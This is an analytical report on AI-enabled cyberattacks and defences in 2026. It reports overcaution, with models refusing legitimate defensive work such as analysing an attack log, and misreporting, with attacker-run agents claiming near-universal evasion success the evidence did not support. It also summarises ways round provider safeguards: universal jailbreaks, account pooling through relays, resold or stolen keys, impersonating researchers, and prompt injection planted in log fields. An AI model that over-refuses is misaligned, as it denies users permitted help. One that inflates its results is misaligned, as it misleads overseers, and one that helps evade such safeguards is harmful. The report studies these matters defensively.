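*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. AI may have contributed to this rise, but so may slower repairs. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of exploited flaws, down from 38%.

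CrowdStrike (2026) reported that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025. This doesn't show how common the attacks are, because a rise from 100 to 189 and a rise from 10,000 to 18,900 are both 89% increases. CrowdStrike also found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another. TechBriefly (2026) puts the increase in speed at 65%, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The 29-minute average covers criminal intrusions generally, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI. Stolen passwords can also speed up an intrusion, and 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware.

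### Hidden AI use and incentives to exaggerate

Investigators often have to infer AI use from the style of the code, as Google's analysts did with the criminals' zero-day. Jia, of the security company ReliaQuest, reports similar signs in web shells and password-stealing programs. These signs can mislead, since an attacker who never used a model may have copied AI-assisted code from a public project. The 110 cases graded as strong in the ledger depend on such inferences.

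Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case that investigators could easily have missed. In May 2026, the company found an attacker's device inside a customer's network, where about a dozen AI agents were developing malware and testing it against security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and did weeks of work in days. In their notes, they recorded near-universal success at evading the products, but the evidence did not fully support this. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

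Sophos could prove that the attacker used AI because they had left the development tools on a device it could examine. It found no sign of AI in the finished malware, so a victim who had only the malware might never have known that AI was involved. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

An AI provider has better evidence, but only about its own users. Anthropic cannot see what people do with DeepSeek's service or with a model on their own computers. Attackers who expect Claude to refuse may use those alternatives instead, so the banned accounts may not be typical. The ledger can't correct for this because 170 of its 289 cases have no model listed.

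Public databases depend on voluntary reports. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of a project that analyses the AI Incident Database, warns that this inevitably leads to some sampling bias. An incident database is the only source for 31 of the cases in the hacking ledger.

Many of the organisations that publish these figures also sell protection. Verizon's report calls for "refinement, not revolution" in security, but the company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says AI is "fundamentally reshaping" the industry. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, whether or not anyone used AI. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) goes further than the press release, with a headline that says AI played a part in 31% of breaches.

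A company's findings can be true even when it has a commercial interest in them. Sophos would presumably gain from announcing a new kind of attack, yet its main conclusion is that AI is "compressing attack timelines, not inventing new attack types". Anthropic has mixed incentives, because reports of misuse embarrass the company but also advertise what Claude can do.

### Autonomous attacks since the start of 2026

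The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", according to TechInformed. It explained that agents could not reliably complete long attacks because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

Some later attempts failed too. In July, OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) described a hacker who directed DeepSeek through the messaging app Telegram. Login barriers stopped the autonomous attacks, but the hacker's manual attacks stole data. The entry's summary is AI-generated. Sophos, writing after the safety review, still considered fully autonomous campaigns unconfirmed at scale.

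The clearest evidence of scale is a Reuters story, recounted by Forlini (2026) in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, about a hacker who released a group of agents on 25 September. Over the next few weeks, without further work from the hacker, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. The models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, cost about $5,000 to run, or roughly $50 per breach. In November, Google reported the exploit_agent attacks, which it considers the first that AI ran from start to finish.

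The safety review's statement was therefore out of date within the year. It also covered only published reports, so earlier autonomous attacks may have gone unnoticed. The ledger now lists 25 attacks that AI ran on its own, but, as with exploit_agent, that number depends on what counts as human involvement.

### Faster attacks or new attackers

Most of the security companies' reports support the view that AI mainly speeds up familiar methods. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) calls AI a "massive friction reducer" rather than an "easy button". Verizon, which has the best numbers for this view, counted the known malware and hacking tools that already used each technique Anthropic's banned users had sought help with. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

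This view explains why defenders keep seeing stolen passwords, phishing and old vulnerabilities even as attackers use more AI. It is also consistent with the small share of accounts that used Claude for lateral movement. But Verizon and Anthropic sorted everything into ATT&CK's existing techniques, and Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. An analysis based on ATT&CK would therefore find familiar techniques even if attackers combined them in new ways. Verizon's incident data also end in October 2025, and Verizon warned that its assessment might be obsolete by publication.

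The other view is that AI changes who can attack and how many victims they can reach. The case for greater scale is strong. Greater scale explains how one hacker could breach about 100 companies for $5,000, and why the number of cases in the ledger where AI did attack work rose from zero in 2024 to 79 in 2026. It is also compatible with Verizon's findings, because an old technique becomes much more dangerous when an attacker can try it on 1,200 websites at once.

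The case that AI lets unskilled people become serious attackers is weaker. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28²). The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, which they think might have indicated a well-resourced group five years ago. But asking for help with a technique is much easier than using it against a real company, and the risk score does not measure whether attacks succeeded.

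THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* reports that the security company Check Point believes AI gives less-skilled criminals access to sophisticated methods. One example is the ransomware group The Gentlemen, which used AI to help build a management tool in three days. But a member of the group warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing". None of these datasets tracks beginners over time to see whether those with AI break into more companies, which would be better evidence.

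## Limiting attackers' access to capable models

Most of the strongest models run on their developers' servers, so an attacker has to send them requests through an account. The developer can refuse the requests, investigate the account or ask for proof of identity. None of these controls works on a model that the attacker has downloaded.

### Refusals, filters and bans

Developers train models to refuse some requests. In its system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, OpenAI describes a policy that permits security education, debugging and human-led searches for flaws in code. The policy forbids developing and spreading advanced malware, along with some work that honest researchers do, such as long automated searches for vulnerabilities. On test conversations drawn from real use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% for following the policy, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5.

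Separate classifiers check the conversation in case this training fails. At OpenAI, a fast classifier picks out conversations on risky subjects, and a slower reasoning model decides whether an answer breaks the rules. Another classifier monitors Sol's internal activations as it writes. If it detects signs of a coming harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a further check has finished.

An attack can also consist of many requests that each look harmless, so providers review whole accounts. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a person. It can then filter the account more strictly, suspend it or ban it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

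According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is also developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps on their own. A ban still comes only after the attacker has used the model, and the attacker may then open another account.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. A defender needs such a demonstration to check that a fix works, but a criminal could use it to break into websites that haven't installed the fix. With its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused the request and offered other help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model wrote the demonstration for a user whom OpenAI had vetted.

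Suppose 1,000 people send the same prompt and 20 of them are attackers. However good it is, a filter that sees only the prompt has to treat everyone alike, so it either refuses 980 defenders or helps 20 attackers. Now suppose the provider checks identities, and 700 defenders and one attacker pass. The provider can answer only those 701 people, in which case it refuses 280 defenders and helps one attacker.

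Longer conversations give a filter more evidence, but attackers can lie about their purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen state-backed hackers present themselves to Gemini as security experts.

### Error rates and complaints

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 filters on difficult cases that specialists had checked. The filters caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases, compared with 94.8% of the biology cases. Many of the cases were borderline, so the filters probably catch a larger share of blatant misuse. The 80.6% figure doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the filters block.

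Some evidence on refusals comes from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak is the company's programme for vetted defenders. Its Blue tier removes the filters around general-purpose models, and its Red tier gives access to models trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each one completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
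|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all of Sol's refusals came from its training. The test used only very sensitive requests, so it doesn't measure how often models refuse everyday defensive work. But it supports the complaints of researchers who were approved to use GPT-5.5-Cyber and still met persistent refusals.

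Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates across the leading models, not just OpenAI's. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the log of the attack on its systems. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting security, because the filters hindered only the defenders.

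### Verified access

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme for verified defenders. By April, the company was focusing less on restricting what models do and more on checking who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Anthropic has a similar programme, which it expanded from one level of access to three in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the tiers:

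| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

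Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government photo ID, and organisations need details such as a registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government.

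Applicants also have to secure their accounts, presumably because a stolen account with relaxed safeguards would be more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one. They must replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer accept static or long-lived keys for Defense Access. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

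Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and by default it keeps users' data to look for misuse. It also warns that its filters may still block permitted work.

OpenAI released its strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, more narrowly. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that the model went first to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers in November, with the rest of that tier to follow within weeks. Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

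Identity checks don't establish whether a user has permission to attack a particular system, which is harder to verify. A registered testing firm could use a model to attack a company that never hired it. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this requirement relies largely on the applicant's honesty. Monitoring might catch a false confirmation later.

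### Jailbreaks, pooled accounts and resale

OpenAI's safeguards rely partly on serious attacks taking dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a filter caught 80.6% of harmful requests and judged each one independently, an attacker would get five in a row past it about once in 3,600 tries (0.194⁵). But a universal jailbreak works on many different requests without being redesigned, so getting one request through makes the next more likely to get through.

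The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live results from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the testers reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks.

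Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts. In May 2026, Google's analysts described hackers who pooled accounts from several providers behind a relay service and automated the opening of new ones, partly to exploit free trials. Resellers can use the same arrangement to sell access to others, sometimes with stolen API keys. Pooling weakens account reviews because each account shows only part of what one person is doing, mixed with other people's requests. It also makes bans less effective because an attacker who loses one account can easily switch to another. Google suggests providers look for signs of relay services in their network data.

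Pooling accounts should be less of a threat to verified access, because a hundred fraudulent accounts would still have the ordinary safeguards. To get broader access, an attacker would need to pass the identity check fraudulently or take over a verified account. A verified customer could also resell access, so Anthropic requires separate approval for any service that these customers offer to clients. It does not yet approve products that let those clients prompt the model freely.

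### What a six-month delay is worth

None of these measures stops an attacker who uses an open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that such models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). In the AI Security Institute's tests, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos came out, which suggests a slightly shorter gap.

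If an open model takes 6.5 months to match a new closed one, defenders have about 28 weeks. A browser maker might get the closed model on its release day, take four weeks to find a flaw and two to fix it, and have nearly all users install the update within another two. Those users would be protected from that flaw after eight weeks, about 20 weeks before the open model arrives.

A company that makes controllers for water pumps might wait eight weeks for access to a capable model, then take four weeks to find a flaw and eight to fix it, so the fix is ready in week 20. If customers update their pumps once a year, they install it 26 weeks later on average, in week 46. By then, attackers have had an equally capable open model for 18 weeks. The danger may begin as soon as the fix is published, because attackers can use a weaker model to work out the flaw from the fix, as exploit_agent does. Publishing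 the fix can therefore end the head start for customers who are slow to install it.

The delay also does little to protect against attackers who don't need the best model. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a gap of 6.5 months means the best closed model can complete tasks about 2.6 times (2^(6.5/4.7)) as long as the best open one can. If the closed model can do a task that takes an expert ten hours, the open one can do a task that takes nearly four. That is probably enough to exploit many old flaws on neglected servers. The hacker who breached about 100 companies for $5,000 shows how much damage cheap models can already do.

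Epoch AI's estimate also assumes that attackers can't use the closed models in the meantime. An attacker with a jailbreak that preserves a model's abilities avoids much of the delay, and one who stole the weights would avoid all of it.

### Government limits on release

The US government has begun to influence when AI models are released. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to one analysis reported in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto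 AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the result is a licensing system in practice.

It is unclear what the 19-day withdrawal achieved. Attackers and defenders could both use other models in the meantime. One of the withdrawn models was Fable, which Willison says is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn flaws into attacks. His impression is that the government did not understand this difference. The government's reasoning is hard to assess from outside. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

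Giving officials early access to a model could help if they use the time to test it and warn the operators of vulnerable systems. It could also delay other defenders' access. If a review delayed a release by 30 days and open-weight developers kept their pace, defenders would lose about 15% of a 6.5-month lead. The loss would be smaller if those developers rely on distilling the closed model, because the review would delay them too.

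### Who gains from restricted release

Restricting access makes most sense for software that one organisation maintains and millions of people use. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the update protects users who would never qualify for Daybreak Red. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that restriction is practical because open access would invite misuse faster than maintainers can review code. Restriction should also deter small groups with moderate skills and little money, because an identity check is a bigger obstacle for them than for a state agency. These groups are among the attackers OpenAI most wants to stop.

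Giving large vendors a head start does much less to protect a company's own supplier portal. No outside vendor will fix that portal's flaws, so the company has to find them before an ARTEX operator does. O'Shei points out that large companies also depend on open-source projects, which don't have corporate security budgets. The maintainers of these projects may face automated attacks without the tools that the companies get.

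The programmes partly address this objection. Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI gives selected maintainers security tools and free credits. But individuals can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are, so they can't use its models for the exploit development reserved for that tier. An independent researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is serious may still do better with an open-weight model.

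OpenAI's case for broad access has become harder to make. In July, it argued that broad access to dual-use abilities was a net benefit because models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. In September, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical," its rating for models that can attack well-defended systems on their own. It still released Astra widely, with stronger safeguards, though it had said beforehand that it would limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

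Giving defensive help to many people and offensive help to few seems a reasonable compromise if approval is quick. A two-day wait uses up about 1% of a 6.5-month lead, while a two-month wait uses up nearly a third. Anthropic's target for Defense Access is therefore encouraging, but the growing queue for Red Team Access hurts the firms that companies hire to test their defences.

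## Patching, detecting and containing attacks at machine speed

Holding back a model gives defenders time, but this helps only if vendors fix their software and owners install the fixes. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers who use tools like exploit_agent, leaving every unpatched machine exposed.

### The race after a patch

As a simplified example, suppose that half of the remaining unpatched machines get a new patch every 30 days. After t days, the unpatched share is

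u(t) = 2^(−t/30)

If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, 50% of machines are still unpatched when it is ready. If a model cuts that time to one day, the number of possible victims nearly doubles, because about 98% of machines are still unpatched.

Owners can do little about that 98%. Even if they patched twice as fast, about 95% of machines would still be unpatched when an exploit was ready on day 1. But the average machine would be exposed for about 21 days instead of 42. That would help a great deal against attackers who work through a list of companies over several weeks, but hardly at all against a group that can attack the whole internet in a day.

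Real patching may be slower than in the example. In *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, Heaton (2026) cites Verizon's finding that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Attackers often need less than a week to exploit a flaw once it is public. An AI agent from the firm Hacktron found a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust, and the flaw was made public in February 2026. In *Google*, Greig (2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven. At the rate in the example, 91% of machines would still have been unpatched on day 4 and 85% on day 7.

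### Zero-days and failed exploits

Faster patching does not help against a zero-day. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. August was only one month, and a single campaign can use several zero-days, but the earlier 2026 rate was already high by past standards. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives yearly totals of 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, or between six and nine per month.

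In September, Google's analysts said that fast exploitation of high-risk flaws explained the rise in attacks better than a flood of new zero-days. Their counts only partly support this. They found 141 exploited flaws of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If there were 11 zero-days a month from January to July, zero-days made up about 70% of the exploited flaws in 2026, roughly the same share as in 2025. So zero-days and attacks on patched flaws seem to have increased together, assuming Google counted both the same way. These figures don't measure how many of the flaws attackers found with AI.

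It can be hard to tell when a flaw has become dangerous, as the many non-working exploits that followed the PHP patches of 21 October show. On 27 October, Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported what appeared to be the first successful attack, which the AI company Perplexity had recorded on its honeypots. Owners who had decided to wait after seeing a week of failed exploits were now at risk. CISA gave federal agencies two days to act (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that an earlier patch had not fully closed, so even owners who had patched promptly in October had to patch again (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

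### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Defenders can use AI to search for flaws as attackers do, and they can fix what they find. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

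Google has built separate AI systems to find and patch software flaws. In July 2025, Google said that the first, Big Sleep, had found a flaw in the SQLite database that attackers already knew about, in time to stop them from using it. The second, CodeMender, writes patches and tests whether they remove the cause of a flaw without breaking anything else. By October 2025, it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, and people had reviewed each fix before it was submitted.

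Project Glasswing is far larger. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used it to give software companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the project found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws are rated high or critical in severity.

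The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either number. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without adding them to any public list.

The open-source work is easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for 22 May, about six weeks after the project began:

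| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model proposed a possible flaw | 23,019 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 1,900 |
| The firm confirmed it | 1,726 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 1,596 |
| The maintainers replied | 1,451 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 97 |

Anthropic sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports to maintainers without outside review, at the maintainers' request, and warned that these might include false alarms. Outside firms had reviewed only the other 467, so more than 1,200 confirmed flaws had apparently not yet been reported. Roughly 20,000 possible flaws had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer.

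### The wait for checking and repair

By 2 November, the number of possible flaws had grown to 37,966, and Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says this looks like a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its comparison is harsher than the data support, because the 37,966 are guesses that may not have been checked yet. In May, 6% of the flaws that maintainers knew about had a patch, compared with 0.4% of all the model's guesses. The ledger also probably misses some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes listed.

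VulnCheck's point about speed is stronger. It had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 possible flaws and only 15 fixes, while known duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. A second discovery does no harm if the finder reports it, but attackers now have capable open-weight models too.

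VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2%, because so many findings were duplicates or later withdrawn. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and that it counts duplicates and flaws nobody intends to fix as true positives. Such findings are real but give a maintainer nothing useful to do. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

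False alarms also take up maintainers' time. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. If each report takes two hours to check and a volunteer has five hours a week, checking all 34 takes about 14 weeks. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company tries to have people review reports before sending them, to suggest fixes and to send reports at a pace maintainers can handle, so some of the delay is deliberate. Sending everything at once would probably not speed up the repairs, because the same few people would have to sort through it.

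Having a model write the patches saves some effort, but somebody still has to review them. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

### Testing and old equipment

After a vendor releases a patch, the owner has to check that it doesn't break anything. This has become harder because there are so many patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious problem, 170 fixes would have a 16% chance of causing at least one, and 1,400 would have a 75% chance. No company runs every Microsoft product, so the risk for any one owner would be lower, but it still grows with the number of fixes.

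The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security as saying that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. A common compromise is to patch a few machines first and wait a day to see whether problems appear. The extra day matters little to an owner who would otherwise take weeks, but it uses up a third of a three-day deadline.

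Old equipment is a separate problem. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that already old systems are now ageing much faster. Some no longer get patches, so their owners can only replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

### The November outages

In November 2026, a series of technology failures made many people suspect that rushed patches were to blame. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report what each organisation said about its own failure:

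| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |

None of these statements mentions patches for flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said AI was not the cause and did not explain what its network fix was for.

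The network failure at the National Security Agency (NSA) is the only case that a named official has tied to security patches. The agency's internal network for classified messages failed on 17 November. Clayton said that patching after the PHP alert had kept some systems, including some at the NSA, from coming back up as expected. The agency said the failure occurred during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true if the maintenance included the PHP patches.

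The evidence about the banks is weaker. Stanciuc relays a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. That may be right, but JPMorgan has not said so publicly. The government and the companies say they have no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack caused them.

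Former security officials warn that pressure to patch quickly can itself cause downtime, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*. System owners therefore have to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of an outage, and patching everything immediately is not always safer.

### Choosing what to patch first

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. The Straits Times cites Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who counts about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which 1,363 (about 1.4%) are known to have been exploited. If system owners could predict which flaws attackers would use, they could leave most of the others unpatched.

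In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set patching priorities based on whether a machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) lists the resulting deadlines as 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies can also meet the shortest deadline by disabling the system or taking it off the internet. This option is useful when equipment is old or an agency has not had time to test a patch.

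However quickly agencies patch under the order, attackers may have breached some of them before the deadline period begins, because the three-day examples that 陳 describes all involve flaws that attackers are already using. Patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so CISA also requires agencies, in certain cases, to check whether someone broke in before they installed the patch.

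### Automatic containment

Some attacks will get in before the patch does, and the defender then has to stop the intruder from going further. Google and its incident-response unit, Mandiant, published guidance in October for what they call "machine-speed intrusions". The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) gives detailed advice on the same problem. Its main recommendations are:

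- **Find forgotten systems.** List everything that is reachable from the internet and take offline what nobody needs.
- **Fix routes before severity scores.** AI agents combine several minor mistakes to reach something valuable, so fix the mistakes that lie on a path to critical systems.
- **Shorten credentials.** Replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that permit only one task.
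- **Contain first.** Set systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, then have staff review what happened.
- **Test continuously.** Use automated attacks on your own network, since an occasional test by people measures resistance only to attacks at human speed.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If a token lasts an hour and a thief takes it at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average, enough for about 750 commands at the speed of Vapor Panda's agents. A 90-day key would have 45 days left on average. But an intruder who controls the system that issues the tokens can request new ones, much as LiteLLM's intruder did by taking over the release pipeline. This is why the FBI also wants tokens to have narrow permissions.

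Automatic isolation can stop an agent before a security analyst has read the first alert, but automatic systems make mistakes. If a company has 5,000 computers and its detector wrongly isolates one in 10,000 each day, it will isolate about 180 computers by mistake every year. If the company has one real intrusion in that time, nearly all of its isolations are errors. Automatic isolation may still be worthwhile if each mistake interrupts one employee's work for an hour. If the machine processes payments for a bank, a single mistake could cause an outage like the one customers noticed in November. It seems sensible to automate the steps that are easy to undo and keep a person on call for the others.

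Attackers can also trigger automatic responses deliberately. If a company locks any account after several wrong passwords, an agent can lock out the whole staff by entering wrong passwords for everyone. The FBI advises companies to investigate suspicious internet addresses before blocking them, because a cloud provider may have since reassigned an address to an innocent customer. Attackers also use the addresses of ordinary households. Google took action against IPidea, a network of home devices that more than 500 hacking groups used to hide their traffic (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

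Another of the FBI's recommendations limits how much of this work a language model should do. The FBI says that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information must be unable to make payments, change records or alter settings without human approval. This would protect companies from prompt injection, but it also restricts models that read security logs, because attackers can influence that text, for example by putting instructions in a username. Such a model could sort alerts for staff, as Hugging Face's does, while ordinary software with fixed rules isolates the machines. The fixed rules would miss some attacks that a model might recognise, but instructions in a log could not make the software isolate the wrong server.

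### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who is now an investor, told Reuters that AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers, because it helps companies find ten times as many flaws. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI makes attacks much easier and is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Both may be right, since Neuberger is mainly talking about finding flaws and Cappos about fixing them.

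In the short run, the gap between finding vulnerabilities and fixing them probably favours attackers, at least against organisations that patch slowly. Attackers can use a model's output with much less checking, because an exploit that works on only one machine in ten is still useful to them, while a patch that breaks that many would be a disaster for its vendor. Attackers also benefit when defenders publish fixes faster than owners can install them.

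Defenders have some advantages even now. They have the source code of their own products, and if they get the best models first, they can search for flaws before attackers do. Searching first helps most if similar models find similar flaws, because fixing what one model finds would then remove much of what an attacker could find with an equally good one. If two searches turned up almost entirely different flaws, the fixes would barely slow the attacker.

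The argument that defenders will gain the advantage in the long run depends on their depleting the supply of flaws. As a rough illustration, suppose programmers add 1,000 flaws a year to a body of software and defenders remove 20% of the total each year. The total settles at 5,000, where removals equal additions. If AI lets defenders remove 80% a year, it settles at 1,250. Vendors could lower the total further by having models check new code before release, when a fix takes little work and there are no machines to patch.

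Two things could make this outcome worse. AI also lets people write far more software, and if the number of new flaws doubled, the total would settle at 2,500 instead of 1,250. Each new model may find kinds of flaws that earlier ones missed, so that software that looked clean needs another round of repairs. How often that happens will depend on how quickly models improve.

Even if the optimistic argument is right, it applies only to software that somebody maintains. A water pump controller that never gets an update keeps every flaw it was sold with, and each new generation of AI models makes those flaws easier to find.
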